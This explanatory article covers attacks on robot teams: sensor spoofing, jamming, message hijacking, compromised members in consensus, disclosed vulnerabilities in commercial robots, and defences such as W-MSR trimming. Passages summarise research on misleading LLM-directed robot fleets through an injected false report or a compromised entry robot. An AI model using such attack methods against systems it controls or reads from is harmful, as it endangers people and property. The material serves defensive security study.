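# Cyber-physical attacks on teams of robots: hijacked communication, falsified observations and their effect on robustness

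## How do robots coordinate, and what can an attacker change?

A multi-robot system consists of two or more robots that share a task and coordinate by exchanging messages, observing each other, or both. Engineers build such teams to move goods in warehouses, fly in formation, search disaster sites and watch for wildfires. A team covers more ground than a single robot and can keep working when one member drops out, but every robot acts partly on data from other machines. Cyber-physical attacks exploit this dependence. The attacker enters through a radio link, a sensor or a computer and causes physical effects, such as a blocked aisle or a crash.

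Some of these fleets are very large. Scott Dresser, a vice president at Amazon's robotics business, said in an October 2026 interview that the company had more than a million robots, most of them for moving goods, as relayed by the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026).

### One control cycle in a warehouse aisle

For example, suppose four robots, A, B, C and D, share an aisle whose floor is a grid of cells, each big enough for one robot. A and B are driving north with loads, C is driving south, and D is waiting its turn to enter at the southern end.

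Every robot repeats the same cycle several times a second. Its software uses readings from wheel counters, a camera and a laser scanner (lidar) to estimate where the robot is and what stands nearby. The robot broadcasts its position and the cells it will enter next, and receives the same information from the others. Its policy, the rule that maps inputs to the next action, then selects whether to drive on, turn or wait. The motors carry out that action, which changes the situation in the aisle for the next cycle. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how robot teams cope with disruption, calls this a perception-action-communication loop. Because of these broadcasts, the feedback that steers robot D passes partly through robots A, B and C.

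An attacker can reach this loop at five points, one of which is the sensor. If an attacker makes D's lidar show open floor where C is standing, D keeps driving. This is an observation perturbation because it changes only the reading and nothing in the aisle. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, traces how a misread object leads to a flawed plan and then a dangerous movement. In a team, the error also spreads to other robots because D broadcasts what it has misread.

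The attacker can instead hijack communication, leaving the sensors alone and changing what the messages contain. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic form, the man-in-the-middle attack. An attacker secretly relays the traffic between two robots that are set up to communicate directly. The attacker can then read, alter, replace or drop each message.

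An attacker can also block messages without changing their content. If a jammer fills the radio channel with noise, D has to act without C's message. D can wait, perhaps for a very long time, or drive on using the last position that C sent.

Messages also carry a sender's name, which an attacker can fake. The attacker may pose as C, or as several robots that do not exist (a Sybil attack), without controlling any real link between team members.

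Finally, an attacker can take control of a robot itself. The compromised robot is still a genuine team member. It has valid keys and is where a robot should be, and its messages pass every check on who sent them. For this reason, Gil and colleagues argue that authentication, the proof of identity, does not establish trustworthiness.

### Whose data each robot relies on

How far a false input spreads depends on how the team coordinates. Below, "trusting" an input means acting on it without an independent check.

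In central coordination, one computer directs all the robots. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) presents a pure case, a demonstrator with seven small robots. Only the server holds the plan, and the robots neither perceive nor message each other, so each relies on the server for everything that concerns the other six. If one robot stalls, another heading towards it will keep moving until the server stops it. Large fleets also use central coordination. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper on models that predict warehouse traffic, describes robots that get their tasks from a centralised coordinator.

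The server also depends on accurate reports from the robots. Cao (2026), in *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution*, presents a coordinator for mixed fleets of carriers and forklifts, which ran for three days in a working warehouse. It releases only a few steps of a route at a time, and a robot may start a movement only once every conflicting movement ahead of it has the status "completed". Cao proves that a feasible plan executed under this rule produces no collisions or deadlocks. The proof accounts for late robots but assumes that the status is true. If the coordinator gets the status from the robot's own report, a false "completed" from robot C sends robot D into a cell that C still occupies. An attacker therefore has reason to target the channel that carries orders and reports. Lee, in *Secure Multi-Robot Systems*, argues that supervisory control over unprotected channels makes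 robot teams more vulnerable to cyberattack.

In peer-to-peer coordination, neighbouring robots exchange data and each decides locally, without a server. An attacker can't take over the whole fleet by compromising one machine, but each robot relies on its neighbours and, through them, on robots it has never exchanged a message with. This matters most in consensus, where robots agree on a common value, such as a meeting point, by repeatedly exchanging their own values. Separate links between robots also allow a Byzantine robot to report different positions to different neighbours, whereas a robot that can only broadcast has to send everyone the same false position. Gil and colleagues use "malicious" only for robots that broadcast false data, but they warn that the meanings of both terms vary between fields.

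Most practical designs mix the two. In *Combining High Level Scheduling and Low Level Control to Manage Fleets* (2025), a scheduler assigns tasks and times, and each robot runs its own short-range controller to follow the schedule and avoid obstacles and other robots. D relies on the scheduler for where to go and on its own sensors to check that the way is clear. A false order to enter the aisle should delay D rather than cause a collision, as long as the lidar works and the attacker has not also compromised it.

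### The same cycle in symbols

Researchers who train robot policies usually describe the team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) gives the standard definition. The world has a true state $s$, here the positions of all four robots and every shelf. Each robot $i$ receives only a local observation $o_i$, not $s$ itself. It keeps a history $h_i$ of its past observations and actions, and chooses an action $a_i$ with probability $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $\pi_i$ is its policy. All the actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, and the team receives a shared reward, for instance one point per delivery.

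When robots communicate, each robot's policy also takes messages as input. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), the policy is $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i, m_{-i})$, where $h_i$ is robot $i$'s history (written $\tau_i$ in the paper) and $m_{-i}$ is the messages from all the other robots. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) separates a message's content from its delivery by multiplying each message by a link status, which is 1 if the message gets through and 0 otherwise.

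All five attack points now have a place in the notation:

- Sensor spoofing replaces $o_i$ with a false $\tilde{o}_i$ and leaves $s$ as it was.
- Hijacking replaces a message $m$ with $\tilde{m}$.
- Jamming sets the link status to 0.
- A forged identity adds messages from a sender outside the team, or puts a member's name on them.
- Control of a robot replaces $\pi_i$ itself, along with the rule by which that robot chooses its messages. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) already treated that rule as a policy of its own.

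In *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026), messages arrive one step late and never directly change the state of the world. A hijacker can therefore do physical harm only through the policy of a robot that receives the message. Whether a false message about C's position leads to a crash, a detour or nothing depends on how D's policy weighs it against D's own observations.

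Nobody can compute such policies exactly for a realistic team. By Amato's counting formula, a robot with five possible actions and only two possible observations has $5^{15}$ deterministic policies over four time steps, about 30 billion. Four such robots have about $10^{42}$ combinations of policies. Developers instead use multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains the policies together by trial and error. In ordinary training, D receives only the messages that honest teammates happened to send.

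### What a threat model has to state

A claim that a robot team withstands message attacks means little unless it specifies the attacker. A threat model describes the attacker's access, knowledge, goals and limits, and how well hidden the attack must stay.

*When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026), a paper on robots that coordinate through language models, states most of this explicitly. Its attacker reaches the team through one "entry robot" and cannot rewrite the low-level controls, tamper with the messaging software or break directly into the central planner. The attacker does not know the model's parameters, its internal prompts, the exact communication graph or the robots' coordinates. The attacker aims to make the whole team's task fail, through unauthorised changes of task, sensing that violates privacy, or unsafe handling of objects. This is a black-box attack, meaning that the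 attacker cannot see inside the target's policy. The attacker can still make educated guesses, since the paper cites work that infers hidden communication structures from queries and visible outputs.

An attacker at the other extreme has a full mathematical model of the team. *Multi-Robot Systems in Adversarial Settings* (Bahrami, 2024) classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge of the system, ability to read its data, and ability to disrupt it. Covert attacks and zero-dynamics attacks, in which the injected commands cancel out in everything the monitor measures, need complete prior knowledge and are the most disruptive. Denial of service needs no prior knowledge and is less disruptive. A defence proved against the well-informed attacker also covers less-informed attackers with the same access, but it may take a lot of resources to guard against an attacker who does not exist. Experiments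 with a weak attacker show only a lower bound on the possible damage.

The attack budget limits how much an attacker can change. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, perturb observations by up to 0.1 on every agent or by up to 0.2 on a single agent. A team that withstands one of these attacks can still fail under the other. Other budgets limit the number of altered bits, captured robots or alarms.

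An attack is stealthy with respect to a specific detector if it keeps that detector's alarm rate close to normal. For example, a false position that passes a speed check may still disagree with the position measured by a ceiling camera.

Security engineers also sort attacks by the property they violate. Bahrami uses the three traditional properties: integrity (the data are trustworthy), availability (the data arrive when the robot needs them) and confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data). Deception attacks violate integrity, and denial-of-service attacks violate availability.

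| Attack | What the attacker does | Point in the cycle | In the aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns the radio channel in interference | Message delivery | D receives nothing from C |
| Replay | Records genuine messages and sends them again later | Message delivery (timing) | D receives C's position from a minute ago |
| Interception and alteration | Relays messages between robots and changes them on the way | Message content | C sends "cell 7", D receives "cell 12" |
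| Forged identity | Sends messages under a member's name or invented names | Identity | D gives way to a fifth robot that does not exist |
| Sensor spoofing | Feeds a sensor a false signal | Sensor input | D's lidar shows open floor where C stands |
| Compromised robot | Controls a genuine team member | The robot itself | C reports cell 12 and parks in cell 7 |

The rows overlap in practice. Gil and colleagues note that deception jamming injects false information instead of blocking true information. They also distinguish two ways of falsifying a location. An attacker can feed C a false satellite signal, so that C miscalculates its position and reports the wrong one, or take control of C and make it report a false position. D receives the same message in both cases.

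### Collisions, and looking for oneself

A robot's false position is more urgent to correct than a false entry in an office database, because the robot is moving while the error lasts. Gil and colleagues cite work in which manipulated lidars give the wrong distance between two autonomous vehicles, which can cause a collision.

A false report can also disrupt robots that never go near the location it describes. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (Khalid and Min, 2026) studies a warehouse in which a false report of an obstacle reaches the language model that directs the fleet. The route planner plans the robots' routes one at a time and enters each in a shared reservation table, which lists the cells already taken at each moment. When the planner sends one robot around the nonexistent obstacle, that robot takes cells that others would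 have used, so the change spreads to them.

But robots can check a claim about a place by going there. In Khalid and Min's model, any robot within sensing range and with a clear line of sight can see whether a cell is free. Their scheme sends a few robots to inspect the cells that matter, gives provisional detours to robots that would otherwise reach those cells too soon, and leaves the rest on their old routes. In their tests, it contained the cascade while deliveries continued. In a purely digital network, by contrast, members can usually check a message only against other messages.

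Checking a teammate's message by looking takes a robot away from its work, and it verifies claims about obstacles and positions much better than claims about the teammate's plans or battery. The robot must also trust its sensor instead of the message. Khalid and Min assume that scans always return the true map, so their results don't cover an attacker who can also spoof the inspector's lidar. Gil and colleagues look for a further check in the physical properties of the radio signal.

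### Attack or fault, robustness or resilience

Sensors also fail, and radios drop messages, without an attack. Gil and colleagues distinguish faults from attacks by strategy. Nobody chooses a fault for its effect, whereas an attacker picks false values to do damage or to escape detection. Suppose dust makes a lidar miss an obstacle once in a thousand scans. Two lidars with independent faults miss it together once in a million, which may be good enough. But an attacker who can blind both will do so when C is in the way, so the one-in-a-million estimate no longer holds. Prorok and colleagues note more generally that well-designed networks can survive random breakdowns and still be fragile under targeted attack. They add that a disturbance can have a purpose without being hostile, as when human drivers compete with automated vehicles for road space.

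A fault and an attack may look identical to D for some time, but redundancy tested only against random failures is poor evidence of security.

Robustness is how well a team keeps performing while it is under attack, and resilience is how well it recovers after an attack has disrupted it. Li, Mao and colleagues turn the distinction into two formulas:

$$J_{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0\Big] \qquad J_{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge t_u} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_u\Big]$$

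Both expressions add up the team's reward $r_t$ over time, with a discount $\gamma$ that gives later rewards less weight, and average over possible perturbations $u$. On the left, the team starts from a normal state $s_0$ and the perturbation continues throughout. On the right, the team starts at time $t_u$ from the state $s_u$ in which the perturbation left it, with no further perturbation.

A team that performs well during an attack may still fail to recover afterward. Suppose the four robots normally make 40 deliveries an hour. One team drops only to 35 under jamming, but its robots get stuck together at the entrance to the aisle and stay there after the jamming stops. Another team drops to 5 but returns to 40 within a minute. Li, Mao and colleagues found learned policies of both kinds. Those that held up under constant noise but could not recover had often been trained on few disrupted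 states.

Not everyone uses "robust" and "resilient" this way. For Prorok and colleagues, a robust team withstands a disturbance without changing its structure, while a resilient one reorganises itself in response to a disturbance that nobody modelled. *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy* (2020) treats robustness as one part of resilience, along with redundancy and resourcefulness. Gil and colleagues call a system resilient if it keeps functioning during an attack. The "resilient consensus" algorithms of control theory follow this last usage, but under the definitions above they are robust, because they keep the honest robots in agreement while others are still sending false data.

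## How have real robots and fleets been broken into?

Most attacks in the research literature begin with an attacker who can already send messages to the robots or controls one of them. Security researchers have gained both kinds of access to commercial robots many times, but usually on machines they had bought for the purpose. There are very few public reports of attacks on robots at work.

The security company IOActive (2026) recounts a 2017 project in which researchers examined more than a dozen robots from makers such as SoftBank and Universal Robots. They found nearly 50 vulnerabilities and used some of them to take over industrial arms designed to work next to people.

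### What robot middleware checks by default

Middleware is the software layer that carries messages between a robot's programs and often between robots. The most popular open-source choice is the Robot Operating System (ROS). In ROS, a camera program publishes its images under a named topic, and any program that needs them subscribes to that topic. The current version, ROS 2, normally sends these messages over the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industry standard. Programs that use DDS find each other automatically if they share a network and a domain number. The domain number keeps neighbouring systems' messages separate, but it doesn't restrict who can join.

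By default, ROS 2 does not check who sent a message or whether they had permission. DDS has a security extension with authentication, access control and encryption, but developers have to switch it on and issue keys to every program. If they don't, anyone on the robots' network can publish a movement command, and the program that drives the motors has no way to distinguish it from a genuine one.

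In *An Investigation of Byzantine Threats in Multi-Robot Systems*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use a threat model in which the attacker fully controls one robot of a team. They justify it by citing the missing checks in ROS, the known but unpatched flaws in many ROS packages, and the fact that anyone could publish a package without a security review. They conclude that a remote attacker can "easily" break in. The 2026 disclosures support the claim that an attacker can take over a robot, but in most of them the attacker has to be close by or on the same network.

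### Unitree's robot dog and humanoid

The Go2 is a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes how Laflamme and another researcher bought one and spent seven days looking for flaws. One of the two flaws they published is a case of the missing DDS checks. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the Go2 did not authenticate or authorise messages on a topic that accepts programs for the robot. An attacker on the same network could therefore run code as root, with full control of the computer, without logging in. The code ran only when somebody pressed a button on the robot's controller, but it survived a restart. The other flaw lets an attacker reach the same component through Unitree's Android app.

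NVD lists no fix from Unitree for the DDS flaw, and the vulnerability tracker OffSeq's *CVE-2026-27509* gives the patch status as unconfirmed.

In August 2026 Laflamme published two separate ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot made by Unitree. Both reach the computer that controls its walking (The Hacker News, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). That computer also handles the cameras and speakers (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, 2026).

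One attack requires the attacker to be on the robot's network, according to *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency. The attacker can connect through an Ethernet cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi access point, according to Laskov's *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (2026).

The other attack starts over Bluetooth. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes it as needing neither pairing nor credentials. That is true of the first contact, but the attacker then needed the secret key that protected the robot's Wi-Fi setup. Unitree's cloud service gave that key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot. Unitree added the check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. Since then, The Hacker News reports, an attacker must either get the key through an account bound to that robot or already have it.

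Unitree also released new firmware on 1 September. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Laflamme said that the firmware reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not verified this.

For robot teams, the most important risk is that an attack could spread from one robot to the next. Laflamme calls the Bluetooth attack "wormable", meaning a hacked G1 could pass it on to another G1 within range. He tested it on two robots in one room, and the cloud fix blocks the exact method he used. An earlier flaw, UniPwn, raised the same concern in September 2025. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found it in two of Unitree's four-legged robots and two of its humanoids. They said an infected robot could find and compromise others in Bluetooth range without human help.

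Both cases weaken a common assumption in threat models, including that of Deng and colleagues, that an attacker controls only one robot. Robots in a fleet often run the same firmware, so a flaw that lets an attacker take over one may let them take over many. Neither case, however, shows a worm spreading through a large fleet.

### One certificate for many vacuum cleaners

In July 2026, a researcher known as tokay0 disclosed a flaw that let an attacker control Shark robot vacuums remotely. Each vacuum identifies itself to Amazon's cloud with a digital certificate, and the manufacturer, SharkNinja, had given some of these certificates far too many permissions. Tom's Hardware reported in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* that a certificate taken from one vacuum could send root commands to others in the same cloud region. The attacker had to obtain one Shark vacuum,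 for instance by buying it, but did not have to go near the victim's. tokay0 tested the attack on a second vacuum he owned, controlling it remotely and watching live video from its camera.

He then watched one cloud region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, of which 673,816 gave a reply associated with the command feature. These figures don't count hacked vacuums, because he tested only his own. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* quotes him cautioning that the number of affected devices is hard to estimate.

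According to Tom's Hardware, tokay0 says he first reported the flaw to SharkNinja on 1 March. The company patched it on 20 July, according to *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026). It fixed the flaw in the cloud, so owners had nothing to install. Rogerson quotes a penetration tester who calls the flaw a classic confusion of authentication with authorisation. The certificate was genuine, but the cloud did not check whether one vacuum was authorised to control another.

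Tom's Hardware compares the case with a similar flaw in DJI's Romo vacuums, which exposed about 6,700 machines in February 2026. DJI patched that flaw within weeks.

Robot vacuums in different homes connect to a common server, which resembles central coordination, but they are not a multi-robot system because they don't share a task. If a warehouse fleet had equally broad permissions, an attacker could command every robot with one stolen certificate.

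### Taking over an operator's session

The Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics and used by armed forces and security teams, has had flaws closer to the communication hijacking that researchers study. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises an INCIBE advisory on three flaws in the robot's controller app. One let anybody on the robot's internal Wi-Fi use its cameras, steering and emergency stop without logging in. Another let a modified app join a live session unnoticed, alongside the real operator. The third let an attacker positioned between the operator and the robot cut the operator off and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE reported no solution for any of them.

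These attacks target the link between a person and a single robot. An attacker who can alter that link can probably alter similar links between robots, but the advisory includes no test of this.

| Robot | Where the attacker has to be | Affected versions | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 (DDS flaw) | On the same network | Firmware 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 (EDU) | None confirmed | NVD |
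| Unitree G1 EDU (network flaw) | On the same network | Firmware up to 1.5.2 | None confirmed | INCIBE |
| Unitree G1 EDU (Bluetooth flaw) | In Bluetooth range | Firmware up to 1.5.2 | Cloud check since July 2026; new firmware unverified | INCIBE, The Hacker News |
| Shark vacuums | Anywhere, with a certificate from the same cloud region | Unknown number of models | Patched in the cloud, 20 July 2026 | Rogerson |
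| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | On the robot's Wi-Fi or local network | Controller app 5.5.0 | None reported | Modern Robotics & A.I. |

### How typical are these flaws?

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in the first analysis, 897 of 1,134 assessed records (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only 8 require someone to touch the hardware. The remaining 229 presumably require existing access to the machine, such as a user account.

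The 79.1% figure also covers drones and AI software, and only 255 records concern robots specifically. For robots, the figure is 65.5%, meaning an attacker can exploit 167 of the flaws over a network with no login and no action by the user. About half of the 255 have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. The group also judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this is its own assessment, not a count of proven attacks.

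The database includes only flaws that researchers have looked for and published, so wireless flaws may dominate partly because they attract attention and bounties. VicOne, a security firm with a commercial interest in the subject, helped build the database, and the Robotic Hacking Village, the group's public programme, lists VicOne researchers as its organisers. Even so, the figures agree with the individual cases. It is realistic to assume that an attacker can join the robots' network, and often that the attacker needs no password.

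In *SoK*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) systematically reviewed work on the security of humanoid, social and service robots from 2015 to 2025. They found 530 papers in four academic databases, read 150 in full and kept 89. From these they extracted 39 attacks and 35 defences, and sorted them into seven layers that run from the physical body through sensors and middleware to interaction with people. About a third of the papers dealt with ROS or DDS.

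They then built a matrix pairing every attack with every defence, weighted it by risk, and used it to score the security maturity of Digit, SoftBank's Pepper, and the G1 EDU that Laflamme later broke into. The scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. They depend on which attacks the literature covers and how the reviewers weighted them, and do not measure how long a skilled attacker would need.

The gaps they found in the literature are more useful for robot teams. Only a few of the papers examined an attack that spreads from one subsystem to another, and researchers usually tested sensor defences against one kind of attack at a time. With so few studies of how errors spread within a single robot, we can't learn much from the published research about how they spread between several.

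### Accidents and attacks on whole fleets

In January 2021, up to 100 drones went out of control during a light show in Chongqing, China, and hit a building. Deng and colleagues cite the crash to illustrate how much damage a fault can do in a connected team. They attribute it to a small bug in the central control computer, so it was an accident, but an attacker who controlled that computer could have caused the same crash.

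Outside interference seems to have brought down 46 drones during a show over Hong Kong's Victoria Harbour in October 2018. The Hong Kong Tourism Board, which organised the show, blamed jamming of the drones' satellite navigation. All the drones depended on the same signal, so jamming could disrupt many of them without an error spreading from one to another. The jamming may not have been deliberate, since a transmitter can disrupt nearby receivers unintentionally. The case is also not evidence of spoofing, which researchers have tried on swarms in experiments.

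Attackers have taken over domestic robots too. In May 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities, drove them around their owners' homes and shouted insults through the speakers, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported later that year.

Few attacks of this kind are publicly known outside war, where armies routinely jam drones. Nearly everything else known about breaking into robots comes from researchers disclosing what they found in the laboratory. Laflamme and tokay0 worked on robots they had bought or were testing. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that anybody had used the Shark flaw against customers, and Surve and colleagues knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid by 2025. None of these cases involves an attacker feeding false positions or observations to a working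 team to mislead the other robots.

The lack of public reports of attacks on robot fleets is weak evidence that they are safe. A warehouse operator has little reason to announce that an intruder stopped its fleet, and may not even know, because a forged message can cause the same traffic jam as a software fault. Researchers also disclose flaws in products they can afford to buy, so their reports cover robot vacuums and robot dogs more than the private fleets of large companies.

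### The US restriction of July 2026

The US government acted mainly on what could happen. On 28 July 2026 the communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added "advanced robotic devices" produced abroad to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. The notice names no country, though the law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* that most observers understand China to be the target. The notice covers far more than humanoids, although press reports often described it as a ban on Chinese humanoids. *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, also lists four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots, which include many warehouse machines.

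The FCC was carrying out a decision by national security agencies. In their determination, the agencies warn of supply-chain dependence and surveillance, and say that hostile actors could use the data these robots collect "to remotely commandeer the robots". According to the Russian news site SecurityLab.ru (2026), the agencies supported their case for the trade restriction by citing UniPwn, a laboratory disclosure, as an example.

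New foreign-produced robot models generally can't get authorisation for sale in the United States unless the Department of War grants an exemption. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), this restriction doesn't affect robots already in use, models the agency approved earlier, or purchases by the federal government. Paganini (2026) reports in *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* that the FCC is allowing security updates for authorised devices until 2029.

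The restriction is based on where robots were made, which is a rough guide to their security. Any manufacturer can leave out an ownership check or issue a certificate with excessive permissions. SharkNinja, a Massachusetts company, did the latter. American warehouses that already run foreign robots can keep them, even if their software has flaws.

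## How can one lying robot pull a whole team off course?

A break-in like those on the Unitree robots can give an attacker control of one genuine member of a team. How far that robot can mislead the others depends on how they use the values it sends. If they simply average the values they receive, one false value is enough to bring every other robot to a place the attacker chooses.

### Averaging with one robot that never moves

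In consensus, each robot starts with a value of its own, such as a heading or a position, and sends it to its neighbours, meaning the robots it has a direct link to. It then replaces its value with a weighted mean of its own and theirs:

$$x_i[t+1] = \sum_{j \in J_i} w_{ij}\, x_j[t]$$

Here $x_i[t]$ is robot $i$'s value in round $t$, and $J_i$ contains robot $i$ and its neighbours. The weights $w_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1.

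Suppose four robots stand along an aisle at 0, 2, 4 and 10 metres and need to meet. Every robot is linked to every other, and all the weights are a quarter. If they all follow the rule, after one round they agree on 4 metres, the mean of their starting positions.

Suppose an attacker controls the robot at 10, and it stays there and keeps reporting 10. After the first round the other three are at 4, as before. In the second round they move to (4 + 4 + 4 + 10) / 4 = 5.5, and in the third to 6.625. Each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 10, so the three robots are at about 9.55 after ten rounds and converge on 10.

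The attacker didn't need to know the weights or send anything unusual. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier proofs that a single robot can bring a whole team to any value just by holding that value constant. If the robot had kept reporting 1,000, the others would have moved toward 1,000.

### Which robots a false value reaches

In this example, the liar has a link to everyone. In a sparser network, other robots unknowingly pass on the effects of a false value. Mustafa and Modares (2018), in *Attack Analysis and Resilient Control Design for Discrete-Time Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that under the standard averaging controller, an intact robot misses the correct consensus value if any chain of links leads to it from a compromised robot. The error depends on how many robots the attacker has compromised, how strong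 the attack signal is and how many robots are reachable. Robots close to the source deviate most.

How far an attack spreads depends on which robots receive data from the attacked one. In one of Mustafa and Modares's examples, robots 1 and 2 receive each other's positions, robot 3 receives robot 2's, and robot 4 receives robot 1's. Nobody receives anything from 3 or 4, so an attack on either affects only that robot. Robots 1 and 2 are "roots", meaning that their values can affect the whole team. Mustafa and Modares add a push of one unit per round to robot 1's motion. The sum of the first two robots' positions then grows by one unit every round, so the whole team ends up drifting away at half a unit per round for as long as the attack lasts.

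An attack on a root can provably destabilise the entire network if its signal shares a natural mode with the robots' motion. For robots whose position is the sum of their past moves, a constant push is such a signal. An attacker who doesn't know the robots' dynamics can identify a mode by eavesdropping on sensor data. Other signals, or attacks on robots that are not roots, shift the robots they can reach without destabilising them.

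The push on robot 1 is an actuator attack. It moves the robot to the wrong position, which the robot then reports accurately. In a sensor attack, the false reading affects the robot's own steering and is also sent to its neighbours. Suppose robot 1's position sensor always reads two units too high. By the same equations, the team splits without drifting, and robot 1 comes to rest one unit below the correct meeting point while the other three stop one unit above it.

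Mustafa and Modares also propose a remedy in which each robot calculates where it should be from a model of its motion and its neighbours' predictions, without using sensors, and corrects its movement by the difference between that position and its actual one. They simulated a leader and five followers, all Sentry underwater vehicles, diving along a wave-shaped path. An attack on one follower's actuators after 61 seconds pushed the vehicles that received its information, directly or through others, away from their intended depths, and the correction brought them back.

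The correction can fully recover a robot whose actuators are under attack. If the attack is on a sensor, the correction stops the error from spreading, but the compromised robot may keep some error itself. The correction also assumes that the attacker has not taken over the whole robot, because the robots also send their predictions to each other as messages. So it doesn't protect a team from a member that sends false data in every message.

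### Discarding the extremes

LeBlanc and colleagues defend against such a member with a small change to the averaging rule, called Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (W-MSR). The designer picks a number $F$, the most liars that the team should tolerate. In every round, each honest robot does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the $F$ largest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
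3. It averages its own value with whatever is left.

The robot at 10 still reports 10, and the honest robots now use $F = 1$:

| Honest robot at | Receives | Discards | Averages | Moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, 10 | 10 | 0, 2, 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 4, 10 | 0, 10 | 2, 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 0, 2, 10 | 0, 10 | 2, 4 | 3 |

After one round, the honest robots are at 2, 3 and 3. They then converge on 3, which is within their original range of 0 to 4.

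The rule never identifies the liar. Suppose a liar's value is above a robot's own and survives the trimming. Then the robot has discarded $F$ other values at least as large. At most $F$ of these $F + 1$ values come from liars, so at least one honest robot has a value that high. The same argument applies to low values. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that honest robots using W-MSR never leave the range of the honest robots' starting values, whatever the network looks like.

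The liar can still steer the honest robots within the range of their starting values, and a believable lie moves them further than an outrageous one. If the liar in the example always reports 4 instead of 10, the honest robots meet at about 3.17, and if it reports 0, they meet at about 0.83. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 nodes and made the best-connected one malicious. It drove the others out of their starting range of 0 to 1 under plain averaging but not under W-MSR, though the researchers note that it could still bring the team to any value within that range.

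This may be harmless if the robots can meet at any point between the honest ones. It's less reassuring when a flock chooses a heading, because if the robots start out facing in all directions, their range of headings excludes almost no direction.

The protection also fails if $F$ is too low. If two robots report 10 while the honest ones, at 0 and 2, still trim one value on each side, the honest robots move to 4 and 6 after one round, outside their original range. A second liar is a realistic risk when the robots share the same firmware. *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (2026) tries to avoid a fixed limit by having robots rate their neighbours.

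### Why being connected is not enough

The robots have to agree as well as stay in range, and trimming can prevent agreement even when no robot is lying.

*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) gives an example that works with eight robots. The robots form two groups of four. Each robot is linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other group. This network is very well connected by the usual measure, because an attacker would have to remove four robots to split it. But if one group starts at 0 and the other at 10, with $F = 1$, every robot receives three values equal to its own and one from its partner, which it discards as extreme, so no robot ever changes its value.

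Some older algorithms need only ordinary connectivity. They can overcome $F$ liars that broadcast the same value to everyone if splitting the network requires removing at least $2F + 1$ robots. If removing $2F$ or fewer robots can split it, $F$ coordinated liars can prevent agreement whatever the algorithm. But these older algorithms typically require every robot to know the whole network. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience* (2022) describes the stronger condition that W-MSR needs as the tradeoff for a rule that takes robots little computation.

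That condition is called robustness, which here describes the graph of links, not the team's performance. A group $S$ of robots is **$r$-reachable** if at least one member has $r$ or more neighbours outside $S$. A graph is **$r$-robust** if, for every two non-empty groups with no member in common, at least one is $r$-reachable. In the eight-robot example, no member of either group has more than one neighbour outside its own group, so the graph is only 1-robust.

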